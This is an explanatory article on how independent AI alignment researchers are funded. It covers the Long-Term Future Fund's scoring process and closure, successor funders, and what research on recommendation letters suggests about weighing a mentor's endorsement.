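# Mentor endorsement as a credential in funding independent alignment researchers

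## Who pays for independent alignment research

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Many people who work on it have an employer, such as an AI company, a university or a government institute. Independent researchers support themselves with personal grants or savings, and no employer or university directs their work.

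Some independent researchers run experiments on language models, for instance in interpretability, which studies what the numbers inside a model compute. Others work on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents, which requires little equipment. Many join an existing research agenda, while others try to start their own. An agenda is a set of connected research questions with a stated view of why answering them would help.

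### What a grant pays for

A grant to an independent alignment researcher is mostly a stipend for some months. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), who both helped run the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), described fictional grants blended from real applications to the fund. One was $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist with a new PhD, living somewhere cheap, to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail. Another was $120,000 for a year's work on a novel approach to interpretability. A third, at the low end, was $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety. Some funders also cover computing, which researchers need if they train or test models. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, offers *Rapid Grants* that pay for computing and software tools as well as time and living costs.

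The grants are modest, but deciding who should get them is hard because an applicant may have only a degree, a thesis and a few essays online, and the money will often run out before anyone can tell whether the research was any good. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes some past recipients on the page for its programme *Career development and transition funding*. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she received a grant for a master's degree and a summer of study. After the degree she co-wrote StrongREJECT, one of the first benchmarks for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), and she has since spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving had to approve her grant without any of this evidence. Bryce Cai planned to work through introductory projects in interpretability and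 related topics, but dropped the plan when a biosecurity organisation offered him an internship, which led to a job. Coefficient Giving chose which cases to publish, so they don't show how often such grants work out, but they do suggest that a written plan can be a poor basis for judging an applicant.

So a grantmaker looks for other evidence, such as the opinion of someone who already knows the applicant's work. That person is often a mentor, an established researcher who supervises a newcomer's project, usually within a fellowship such as MATS. A sponsor is an established researcher willing to vouch for an applicant to funders. Mentors often become sponsors, but an applicant can have either without the other, and some have neither.

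### The Long-Term Future Fund

For most of its life, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for independent alignment researchers to apply for funding. It began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. A handful of fund managers, nearly all part-time, decided who received the donors' money.

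In 2019 and 2020 the fund ran three grant rounds a year and gave away about $450,000 in each. It received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. A new chair took over in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. Zhang and Parikh report that between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant was slightly smaller than in 2020, at $34,600, so the growth came from making more grants. The share of applications that succeeded rose from about one in six to three in ten.

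The staff did not grow to match. Fund managers typically worked on the LTFF for three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. About 17 applications arrived every week. A single manager investigated most of them, and the chair then reviewed each one. Managers scored applications and funded those that scored above a threshold. Half of the people who applied between January 2022 and April 2023 waited longer than 29 days for an answer. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors to this field, collapsed in November 2022, which brought the fund more applicants when less money was available.

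A manager with five hours a week cannot reconstruct a year of someone else's thinking about agent foundations. A mentor who has supervised the applicant for three months has already done part of that work, and calling the mentor takes little time.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) historically got about 40% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy switched to matching other people's donations, giving two dollars for each dollar they gave, while the fund tried to become more independent. By the time it closed, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million.

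### Why the fund closed

EA Funds announced the closure of the LTFF and launched the Transformative AI Fund on 11 August 2026, the date listed for both announcements on EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* tag page. Parikh (2026), who had led the LTFF, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. He wrote in his own voice and noted that other managers might disagree with parts of it.

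One reason was that the fund had become less necessary. Few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran high-volume programmes. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons. And grants to individuals had become a legal burden. Paying a person is more complicated for a charity than paying another charity, and Parikh found that he was deciding which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. In August 2025 EA Funds was already asking individual applicants on its website to allow extra time after a pause in grantmaking.

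Parikh's remaining reason is that people who make grants full-time spend too little of their week on research, or on building organisations, to develop deep views of their own. He thinks this makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that are overlooked or low in status. The LTFF had tried to avoid this problem by relying on managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. If he is right, the problem is worst for applicants with unfamiliar ideas, because a grantmaker who cannot assess an idea will want a second opinion, and few people will be able to give one.

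Parikh argued against EA Funds keeping the LTFF's name under new staff, because the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and a new team should earn its own. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, took the same view. In its *Transformative AI Fund* profile, it declines to apply its favourable 2023 evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund, which it expects to evaluate in early 2027.

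Of the roughly $3.7 million left, Parikh and his colleagues kept control of about $2.8 million for people who had already applied and for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Small donors lost a second option at about the same time. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund after a last round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

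### Who funds individuals now

The Transformative AI Fund comes closest to replacing the LTFF. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page invites applications from individuals and organisations at any time. This was the part of the LTFF that Parikh most wanted to preserve, a well-known place where people with early-stage projects could apply "without needing an introduction". The fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, starting before the end of 2026. Until those appear, outsiders cannot tell how often applicants without an introduction get funded.

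The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is older, and its team has much closer ties to the LTFF. Parikh is its managing director. When it launched in December 2023, the fund said it would focus on technical research, policy and training new talent, and the only grants it could show at first were ones its team had made through the LTFF (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2023). It has since leaned towards active grantmaking, looking for projects itself instead of waiting for applications. This is less useful to researchers the fund doesn't know, because it has to find them first.

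Lightcone Commons pools money from several funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected them to give away between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million on condition that others put in as much. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, tentatively offered about $5 million. The LTFF and the ARM Fund each planned to add about $2 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how far. Habryka's team helped develop this method for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Individuals can apply from most countries. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October.

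Coefficient Giving has far more money than any of these, but it offers less to someone who wants to pursue a research question. The career programme that paid for Souly's degree supports independent study, and it asks applicants to explain how the grant will help them into a useful career. A separate programme for building up the field also accepts individuals, but *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says the programme is not primarily meant for direct research. Outside its open programmes, Coefficient Giving rarely funds proposals it did not ask for, according to its *Apply for Funding*.

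BlueDot fills some of the gap. By late 2026, its *Career Transition Grants* had paid out $5.3 million in 84 grants, about $63,000 each, and recipients may spend the time producing research. BlueDot has also made 1,359 Rapid Grants, averaging a little over $3,000. From May 2026, BlueDot helped Coefficient Giving evaluate applications to its career programme for some weeks, so the two funders' judgements of the same person are not fully independent. Manifund is another source. Its *Where regrantors give* counts $5.1 million given by 22 regrantors, who each receive a budget to award on their own judgement.

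Larger sums for alignment research tend to reach people through institutions. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million available and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round.

Where applicants live also affects whether they can be funded. Habryka has found it close to impossible to send grants to Russia or India, although he may look for a way to pay people in India for services instead. BlueDot cannot send money to Russia, India or China.

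The main programmes differ in size, speed, and what they tell applicants about references. A reference is the opinion a funder gets by asking someone the applicant named.

| Programme | Grant to an individual | Time to a decision | Published information on references |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No published figure | None on the fund's public page |
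| *Lightcone Commons* | No fixed size | About two months from the first deadline | Four required sections, none of them for references |
| Coefficient Giving, career programme | Depends on the applicant's budget | Aims for six weeks | No letter among the listed materials; outside advisers may review |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks | May contact a reference if it could change the decision |
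| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About five days | None, but course participants and active community members have better odds |

None of the five requires a letter of recommendation, according to what they publish, so an unknown researcher can at least get an application read. But other people's opinions still matter later. BlueDot contacts references when their answers might change the decision, presumably in close cases. At Lightcone Commons, an evaluator can recommend someone who never applied, which helps people whom evaluators already know, and most of the funders there will rely on an evaluator's judgment.

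The LTFF has faced the question of how much a mentor's endorsement should count. In an aside to the 2023 list of fictional grants, Zhang described a familiar sort of applicant: a student or recent graduate, perhaps mentored by a fairly prominent researcher, who wants six to twelve months' pay for a project. The mentor is excited about the project, but the fund managers and some of the advisers they consult are not. Zhang guessed that a typical application of this kind, with nothing else remarkable in it, would have fallen a little short of the fund's bar in early 2023 but just cleared the lower bar it used before November 2022. The same applicant with the same mentor might therefore have been funded one year and rejected the next. The mentor has seen the applicant work and may understand the research better than anyone at the fund, but the managers can compare the application with hundreds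 of others and have no student of their own among the applicants.

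## What a mentor's endorsement tells a grantmaker

The mentor in Zhang's example was excited about a project. Grantmakers also receive other kinds of endorsements, and an enthusiastic email doesn't always show what the mentor is enthusiastic about.

### What exactly the mentor endorses

Suppose a fellow spends ten weeks testing whether small language models can hide information from a monitor, then applies for a year's stipend to work on a different question of her own. Her mentor could help her application in several ways.

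A mentor might write of a former fellow, "She's the quickest experimentalist I've supervised." He watched her work, so this is good evidence that she can get experiments running. It is weaker evidence that she can choose what to test, especially if he chose the fellowship project. It is almost no evidence about her new research question, which they may never have discussed.

A mentor could praise the project by saying, "Somebody should be working on this." He could say the same if a stranger submitted the proposal, so a grantmaker can't learn from it whether the applicant is the right person for the job. The value of the praise depends on how well the mentor understands the area.

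A mentor could promise to supervise the applicant, say for an hour a week. That would take him about fifty hours over the year, so he has a reason not to offer it to everybody. Supervision also directly improves her chances of success, because he may notice in the second month that an experiment can't work. The risk is that he gets busy and they end up meeting only once a month.

A paper co-written by the mentor and the researcher shows that the researcher helped to finish it and that the mentor was content to share the credit. It doesn't show who had the idea. The order of names helps a little, since in many experimental fields the first author has usually done most of the work. The grantmaker can at least read the paper.

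A mentor can write an informal introduction ("you two should talk") in a minute. It suggests that he doesn't expect the conversation to embarrass him, and it may lead the grantmaker to read the researcher's application more closely. But he may not have considered whether anyone should pay her for a year.

A mentor's praise of a researcher can't substitute for a judgement of her project. Suppose the praise convinces a grantmaker that she has an 80% chance of carrying out the research well, but the grantmaker thinks the question has only a 25% chance of leading anywhere useful. If the two are independent, the grant has a 20% chance of producing something useful, and further praise that raised the 80% to 95% would raise the total only to about 24%. In practice they are somewhat related, because a good researcher may notice that a question is hopeless and switch to a better one. A funder who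 mainly wants to start someone's career, as Coefficient Giving did with Bryce Cai, can also reasonably care less about the plan.

### Why the mentor may know better

The mentor has seen things that an application form doesn't show, such as how the applicant reacted when a result failed to appear on a second run. *Can we anticipate graduate student success if we can't assess it?*, a commentary from the American Society for Cell Biology, ties the value of an adviser's letter to how long the adviser has observed the student in the laboratory. By that standard, ten weeks of close supervision is decent but not exceptional.

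A mentor who has supervised a dozen fellows can also rank them. "Third best of twelve" is much more useful to a grantmaker than "excellent", and a first-time mentor can't make that comparison.

Mentors also put their own reputations at risk when they endorse an applicant. Only a handful of funders support independent alignment researchers, so a mentor who oversells one applicant may be trusted less by the same funders the next year. This discourages overselling only if somebody remembers who endorsed whom and checks how the research turned out, which can take years.

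Economists who recommend students for PhD programmes face even less of a check. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied 6,320 applications to a leading American programme, with about 20,000 letters. They point out that nobody pays the letter writers or formally evaluates their accuracy. Game theorists call this "cheap talk", because making a claim brings the speaker no direct penalty or reward. A letter writer who only wanted to get students admitted would give all of them top marks, and on a form asking for a comparison with the student's peers, over half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5%. But the ratings did vary, and admissions committees relied on them, which Bai and colleagues take as some evidence that letter writers and committees share an interest in good matches.

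### What makes endorsements too favourable

The obvious problem with a mentor's endorsement is leniency. A mentor risks little by praising a former fellow, and an honest reservation might cost the fellow a year's income. Most negative opinions also never reach the grantmaker, partly because the applicant chooses whom to name. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a blog post on the research, notes that people don't ask those who dislike them for a letter, and that many writers decline if they could only write a weak one.

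It seems hard for a grantmaker to correct for inflated endorsements by discounting them all a little. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of how PhD programmes select students, describes an experiment by Nicklin and Roch in which readers knew that some letters were inflated but were still more likely to hire the people with those letters.

Friendship can have the same effect, and in a small field mentors and former fellows often stay in touch. Bai and colleagues cite some evidence from ordinary hiring, an experiment by Beaman and co-authors in which workers recommended people for jobs. When the workers' pay depended on how well the new person performed, they became less likely to recommend relatives. Mentors don't have such a bonus at stake, though they may risk some of their reputation.

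A mentor with a research agenda also has an interest in getting people to work on it. If a fund pays his former fellow to continue that research, the mentor gains a year of labour without having to find the money. This matters even if he is honest, since someone who has spent five years on an agenda presumably believes in it. But a grantmaker has more reason to discount his view of the project than his view of the person, because the mentor gains little from filling his agenda with people who can't do the work, and loses time if he has promised to supervise them.

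Even honest mentors use different scales, so one may write "solid" where another would write "brilliant". NeoAcademic reports that a letter may depend more on the writer's personality than on the candidate's ability. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 people seeking jobs after a doctorate. Full professors were more likely than other writers to recommend a candidate to a top department, and female writers were less likely to do so than male writers. Letters for Asian candidates were 30 to 40% less likely to contain such a recommendation.

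One remedy is to compare a mentor's rating of an applicant with the mentor's usual rating. Bai and colleagues subtracted each letter writer's average rating from their rating of a particular applicant. Applicants rated above their letter writers' averages were more likely to get into a top-ten programme, even after allowing for the original ratings. A fund could do the same with a mentor who has endorsed ten earlier applicants, but not with one it has never heard from.

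### Turning an endorsement into a probability

A grantmaker can express the strength of a mentor's endorsement as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a mentor is to endorse an applicant who would do good work than one who would not.

All the figures in this example are invented. Out of 100 applicants, 20 would do good work and 80 would not. Their mentors endorse 70% of the good applicants and 20% of the weak ones.

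- The mentors endorse 14 good applicants (70% of 20) and 16 weak ones (20% of 80), which makes 30 endorsements.
- Of those 30 people, 14 are good, so an endorsement raises an applicant's chance from 20% to about 47%.
- The other 70 people include 6 good applicants and 64 weak ones, so the lack of an endorsement lowers the chance to about 9%.

The likelihood ratio of the endorsement is 70% divided by 20%, or 3.5. To apply it, the grantmaker converts the starting chance of one in five to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.875, and dividing 0.875 by 1.875 converts these to a probability of 47%. For a missing endorsement, the ratio is 30% divided by 80%, or 0.375, and the same steps give a probability of 9%.

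More than half of the endorsed applicants in this example are still weak, even though the mentors are fairly good judges, because there are four times as many weak applicants as strong ones. If half of all applicants would do good work, the same endorsement would raise an applicant's chance of doing so to 78%. If only one in twenty would, it would raise that chance to just 16%. So a grantmaker needs a rough idea of how many applicants in the pool would do good work in order to interpret an endorsement.

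The ratio also depends on whom the mentor turns down:

| Invented mentor | Endorses, of the good | Endorses, of the weak | Likelihood ratio | Chance if endorsed | Chance if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor above | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 47% | 9% |
| Endorses nearly everyone | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |
| Endorses very few | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% | 15% |

Praise from the mentor who endorses nearly everyone moves the grantmaker's estimate by only one percentage point. If he endorsed weak applicants at the same 95% rate as strong ones, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 and his praise would provide no evidence. His refusals can still be informative because they are so rare. Praise from the mentor who endorses very few people is strong evidence, but its absence counts only slightly against an applicant.

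If half of the applicants come from the first mentor and half from the one who endorses nearly everyone, an endorsement raises the chance to only 27% when the grantmaker can't tell which of the two gave it. The difference in the mentors' standards mostly hurts fellows whose mentor is careful.

The 9% applies only to someone whose mentor had the chance to endorse them and didn't, so it doesn't apply to an originator (a person proposing a direction that no established researcher is pursuing) who has no mentor to ask. A grantmaker may multiply by the ratio again only for evidence that adds new information. If a mentor wrote a reference for someone and also awarded them a fellowship place, his view should count only once.

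The same caution applies when the mentor praises a paper that the grantmaker has already read. Bai and colleagues apply similar reasoning to evidence that comes as a score. They treat a test result and a set of letters as two noisy measures of an applicant's hidden ability, each of which has a correlation γ (gamma) with that ability. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, each should get a weight proportional to γ / (1 − γ²). A measure with a γ of 0.6 then gets four and a half times the weight of one with a γ of 0.2. A measure unrelated to ability gets no weight, and it makes sense to ignore an informative one only if the other is perfect. Mentors who have read the applicant's papers will share some of the grantmaker's errors, so their opinion should get less weight than the formula gives it.

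### How well recommendation letters predict

No measured rates lie behind the invented mentors. The nearest data come from university admissions and academic hiring.

*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) pooled the existing studies that compared letters with students' later outcomes, including grades, performance ratings, research output and degree completion. Letters correlated positively but weakly with several of these. They seemed most useful for predicting who would finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation.

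Admissions committees already have grades and test scores, so the more practical question is what letters add. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports that Kuncel and colleagues found letters slightly improved predictions of faculty ratings and PhD completion, but not of graduate grades. Letters correlated only weakly with the GRE, the standard American test for graduate applicants (0.14 with the verbal part and 0.08 with the quantitative part), and much more strongly with applicants' personal statements (0.41). Letters therefore contain something that tests miss, though some of it may be the same self-presentation found in personal statements.

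In the invented example, the mentor endorses 70% of the good applicants and 20% of the weak ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.44 between endorsement and good work. If mentors still endorsed 30 people in 100 but the correlation were only 0.2, an endorsement would raise the chance of good work from 20% to about 32%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 15%. If real endorsements are no better than typical letters, the example's 47% chance of good work after an endorsement is too high.

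The evidence is also thin. According to NeoAcademic, the largest analysis by Kuncel and colleagues covered 16 studies, and most covered five or six. These studies had to turn each letter into a number, while committees usually read letters for a general impression. Committees may lose some of the information that way, according to NeoAcademic.

Still, other evidence also predicts research output poorly. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports that GRE verbal and quantitative scores correlate with it at just 0.07 and 0.08. A weakly predictive letter may be no worse than the other evidence in the file.

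*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) found that recommendation letters predicted students' publications better than any other measure it examined. The study followed 280 students who began biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Letter writers had rated each student from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). Students who went on to publish three or more papers as first author had an average rating of 1.60, against 1.93 for those who had only helped on other people's papers. Test scores, grades, months of earlier research experience and scores from half-hour interviews with about five faculty members did not differ between the groups. The interview result should interest grantmakers, who often rely on little more than a short call, although interview data existed for only 142 students.

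The finding has some limitations. Students who published nothing had an average rating of 1.82, better than those who had helped on papers, and the gap between them and the most productive group could easily be due to chance. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* also objects that Hall and colleagues sorted students into groups without reporting correlations, and that a selective programme leaves only a narrow range of students to compare. People with poor test scores probably got in because something else in their application was strong, which can hide a real effect of the scores. The same selection can hide an effect of letters.

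*Predicting Trainee Therapists' Abilities with Letters of Recommendation Part 1* (Hoffman, Jarrard and colleagues, 2021) compared letter writers' ratings of 45 trainee therapists with how volunteer clients later rated four sessions with them. It found no relationship, probably because nearly all the trainees had been good enough to get in and so had high ratings. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that letters may be better at ruling people out than at ranking those who remain. The same is true of endorsements from the mentor in the table who endorses nearly everyone.

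### Who is recommending

Who writes the letter seems to matter a good deal. Bai and colleagues compared people who wrote one letter to the programme over seven years with those who wrote two or more. The repeat writers gave lower ratings on average, and their ratings tracked applicants' test scores more closely. They also tended to be better known. About 54% of those who wrote five or more letters ranked in the top tenth of research economists, against 12% of those who wrote one. Even so, letter writers often disagreed widely about the same applicant.

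Bai and colleagues had data on the later careers of people who applied from 2013 to 2015. After accounting for the PhD programme each person attended, they found that a score built from the letters and ratings still predicted who became an assistant professor at a top-ten department, while test scores no longer did. However, only 52 of the 2,456 applicants got such a job, and the researchers had chosen the weights in their score by looking at whom committees admit.

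A letter writer's prominence can predict an applicant's success, whatever the letter contains. Grove and Wu (2007), in *The Search for Economics Talent*, traced all 344 people who had applied to a top-five economics programme in 1989. They knew who had written the letters but had not seen them. Seventeen years later, applicants with a letter from a leading economist were about 24 percentage points more likely to have finished a PhD than similar applicants without a letter from any prominent or active researcher. Among those who finished, applicants with a leading economist's letter were 23 points more likely to have published at least one journal article. The difference in publishing in one of the four leading journals was too small to distinguish from chance.

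Grove and Wu also found that only 16% of applicants with foreign degrees had a letter from a leading or active researcher, compared with 42% of those with American degrees. Yet the applicants with foreign degrees were more likely to finish a PhD and, among those who did, to publish in a leading journal. They lacked well-known letter writers because of where they had studied, so the lack of such a letter was poor evidence about their ability.

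A recommendation letter may seem accurate partly because it influences the people who read it. Hirtle and Kovner found that candidates with a top recommendation got better first jobs and published more. They found similar results when they looked only at differences in letter quality that came from some writers being habitually more generous than others, and concluded that better letters partly cause better careers. This holds only if generous writers don't also help their students in other ways, such as teaching them more or calling friends at good departments, and such help is hard to rule out. If Hirtle and Kovner are right, though, grantmakers should be wary of their own track record. When an endorsed applicant gets a grant and publishes after a year of research, while an applicant without an endorsement goes back to a job and publishes nothing, the mentor will look like a good judge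 of talent even if the grant made the difference.

### From admissions to grants

None of these studies concerns research grants. All of them test judgements about people, so they don't show how well a mentor can judge a project, which is the harder part of many grant decisions. Their outcomes are also easier to measure than what an alignment funder wants. A researcher can finish a degree, publish several papers and get a good job without making AI systems any safer.

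In other respects a grantmaker may be better placed than an admissions committee. Applicants to an open fund vary more than students already admitted to a selective programme, so mentors should have more differences to notice. A mentor whose fellows apply to the same fund every year resembles the repeat letter writers, who distinguished better between applicants. A grantmaker can also call the mentor and ask how this fellow compares with the last ten, which parts of the joint paper she did, and whether the mentor has read the new proposal. Research gives some support for asking every mentor the same questions. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports limited evidence that a standard format reduces bias in letters, and stronger evidence that it makes job interviews more accurate. NeoAcademic recommends scoring each letter, say from 1 to 10, and combining the score with the other evidence by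 a fixed formula. A fund that kept these scores, along with the mentors' names and what each applicant went on to do, could eventually replace the invented percentages with percentages from its own records.

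## How the Long-Term Future Fund weighed references against its own judgement

The LTFF, which closed in 2026, scored applications but, as far as its public posts show, not the people who recommended the applicants. Its managers explained how they reached decisions, most fully in the summer of 2023, when they were trying to raise money. They also wrote up some grants and, in a few cases, mentioned what a reference had added.

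### From an application to a score

The chair assigned each application to one manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded its funding bar, as Zhang and Parikh explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*.

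In principle, a zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. In practice, one manager who weakly suspected slight harm would still give a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote the doubt, while another would give a negative score and offer to change or delete it if others felt strongly. The scores were also imprecise except near the bar, because managers were mainly trying to decide whether an application was above or below it.

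The fund raised its bar for grants as money became scarcer. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. *April 2023*, one of the fund's reports on its recent grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), estimates that the higher bar of late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022.

A mentor who convinced the investigator helped an applicant much more when nobody else voted. In a hypothetical case, a manager investigates an application, has an enthusiastic call with the applicant's mentor, and gives it a 4. Two colleagues who have read only the application give it a 2 and a 1. The average is about 2.3, which would have earned a grant in the summer of 2022 but not in the spring of 2023. If the two colleagues never score the application, the average is 4, which clears all three bars.

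Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that passed an initial screening. These rates imply that managers rejected about a quarter of all applications without a full evaluation, presumably without calling any references.

### How many people judged each grant

The fund's managers gave different answers when asked how many of them assessed each grant. Most of these answers come from a public question session hosted by Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Habryka wrote there that, for the vast majority of grants, one manager did the evaluation and the chair then checked that the decision made sense. Another answer was that two or three people evaluated each grant. Someone else at the fund added that more people tended to look at grants that were large, risky or close to the funding bar.

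These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an investigator and a chair are already two people. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), Asya Bergal, then the chair, described much the same arrangement as Habryka did.

One manager estimated that the fund had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. If a full-time job is 1,800 hours a year, the 878 applications from the year to March 2023 got at most about three hours each. That is enough time to read an application and a paper or two and make a phone call.

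The managers also had less time to argue with each other. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and Habryka said managers had barely had time to discuss grants in the preceding months. Colleagues were therefore less likely to object when a manager gave too much weight to a friend's praise.

Bergal couldn't tell how far to trust a summary of an applicant's case from a manager she considered weaker, so she felt she had to read the full application. The time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its investigator had been at the fund.

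Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, thought the lack of time made the fund insular. In a comment on Bergal's post, she wrote that managers relied heavily on their personal networks and deferred to other people's impressions of applicants, which made people they already knew of much more likely to get money. She had seen the same habit elsewhere in effective altruism but thought it was particularly severe at the LTFF. Her account is one manager's recollection and includes no figures, but it is first-hand.

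Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was fairly confident that hiring weaker managers would lead to worse grants, because some had wanted to reject applications she thought were excellent or had missed serious drawbacks. She was less sure whether faster decisions might make up for this. The choice also mattered for references, because a manager with more time can check a mentor's claims against the applicant's work, while one with more expertise may not need the mentor's opinion of the project at all.

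### When no manager believed in the project

A manager who takes an inside view of a project uses her own understanding of the research to judge questions such as what an experiment could show and whether the result would help make AI systems safer. A manager who takes an outside view relies on signs such as the applicant's track record and endorsements, without assessing the research.

Zhang described two kinds of disagreement among the fund's managers. Sometimes one manager championed a project that another thought was useless for reducing catastrophic risks. At other times no manager found a project promising on the inside view, but the applicant had done useful work before, or people who had done useful work endorsed the project. Managers differed over how much weight to give this outside evidence. Zhang didn't say which managers gave it more weight or how the votes usually went.

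Zhang describes the endorsers as having good research records. That seems like a sensible filter, although a good research record doesn't necessarily show that someone can pick useful projects. A manager who relied on such a person was taking an outside view twice, first trusting the endorser because of past papers and then trusting the project because of the endorser.

The fund said it preferred to rely on its managers' own views. Zhang and Parikh wrote that it tried to be very willing to fund "weird things" if managers believed on the inside view that the projects would matter. That only works if the managers can follow the research. When the fund was looking for a new chair, Zhang put a deep technical background first among the qualities it needed, because otherwise mediocre scientists or non-technical people might end up setting the research agenda. He didn't think his own technical understanding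 was deep enough for the job. Bergal reported that technical alignment managers were especially hard to hire, largely because people wanted to focus on their own work.

Managers could defer on some questions but not others. Zhang said that an Open Philanthropy grant had little effect on how good he thought a project was. But he spent less time checking for reputational risks when Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, because he thought it was good at avoiding them. In technical areas where it had experience, such as biosecurity, he might ask it for a quick explanation of its decision, since its staff often knew important facts that he didn't.

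A mentor could help an application without vouching for it. When asked about junior researchers in AI governance, one manager counted access to good mentors in an applicant's favour because it made the applicant less likely to become directionless or depressed. For this purpose, it matters whether the mentor will keep meeting the applicant, even if the mentor is a poor judge of talent.

The fund's managers had already disagreed about whether people should work alone at all. In the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) question session, *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!*, Adam Gleave, then a manager, said he found it hard to believe that many people would do great work independently. He was open to funding them, but he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. Other managers worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially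 universities, and were more willing to fund independent research. Regular supervision would have answered part of the objection for a manager with Gleave's view.

### What the fictional applications show

The fund published three lists of fictionalised applications. For the list in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and calculated how far down the ranking different budgets would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each of the resulting groups, and Zhang altered and blended them. The details are fictional, but each application's place on the list reflects real scores.

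The theoretical computer scientist who wanted $55,000 for a year's work is in the top group, meaning the fund would have made the grant even if it had only $100,000 to spend in six months. Zhang called the applicant "highly-recommended" and described nobody else on the list in a similar way. This suggests strong recommendations could accompany a very high score, but it doesn't show that they caused it. The applicant also had a relevant PhD and low living costs, and Zhang and Parikh warned that their short descriptions left out much of what they knew about applicants.

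The student whose mentor was excited about a project that the managers found unexciting did much worse. Zhang used this student as an example of a class of applications from undergraduates and recent graduates of leading universities. Others in the class wanted to take an introductory course on AI safety, or to spend some months reading and thinking about which catastrophic risks were most pressing. They had some relevant experience but nothing exceptional. Zhang guessed how a typical application in this class would have fared against the fund's two earlier bars, which implies a median score between 2.0 and 2.5.

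That guess covers the whole class, so an applicant with an enthusiastic mentor may well have scored above the median. Still, Zhang said that more signs of dedication, a stronger track record, exceptional talent, or other signs of a notably successful career ahead would have improved his impression of such an applicant. He didn't list more enthusiasm from the mentor about the project. But a mentor could have supplied evidence of exceptional talent, so a reference about the student might have helped more than one about the research.

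Two applications in the bottom group had some outside approval too. A PhD student wanted $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference, which had presumably accepted it, but the managers didn't think the research would have much impact. A junior software engineer wanted $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution, where someone was presumably willing to host them. Funding either application would have required a lower bar than the fund had ever used.

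The fund's later lists rarely mention mentors. In November 2023 it described ten applications that it had very narrowly rejected for lack of money, and none of the descriptions includes a mentor or a reference. They list the applicants' papers, degrees, jobs and earlier grants. One rejected applicant, who wanted $50,000 for nine months of independent research on lie detectors for language models, had two workshop papers and a fairly successful earlier grant from the LTFF.

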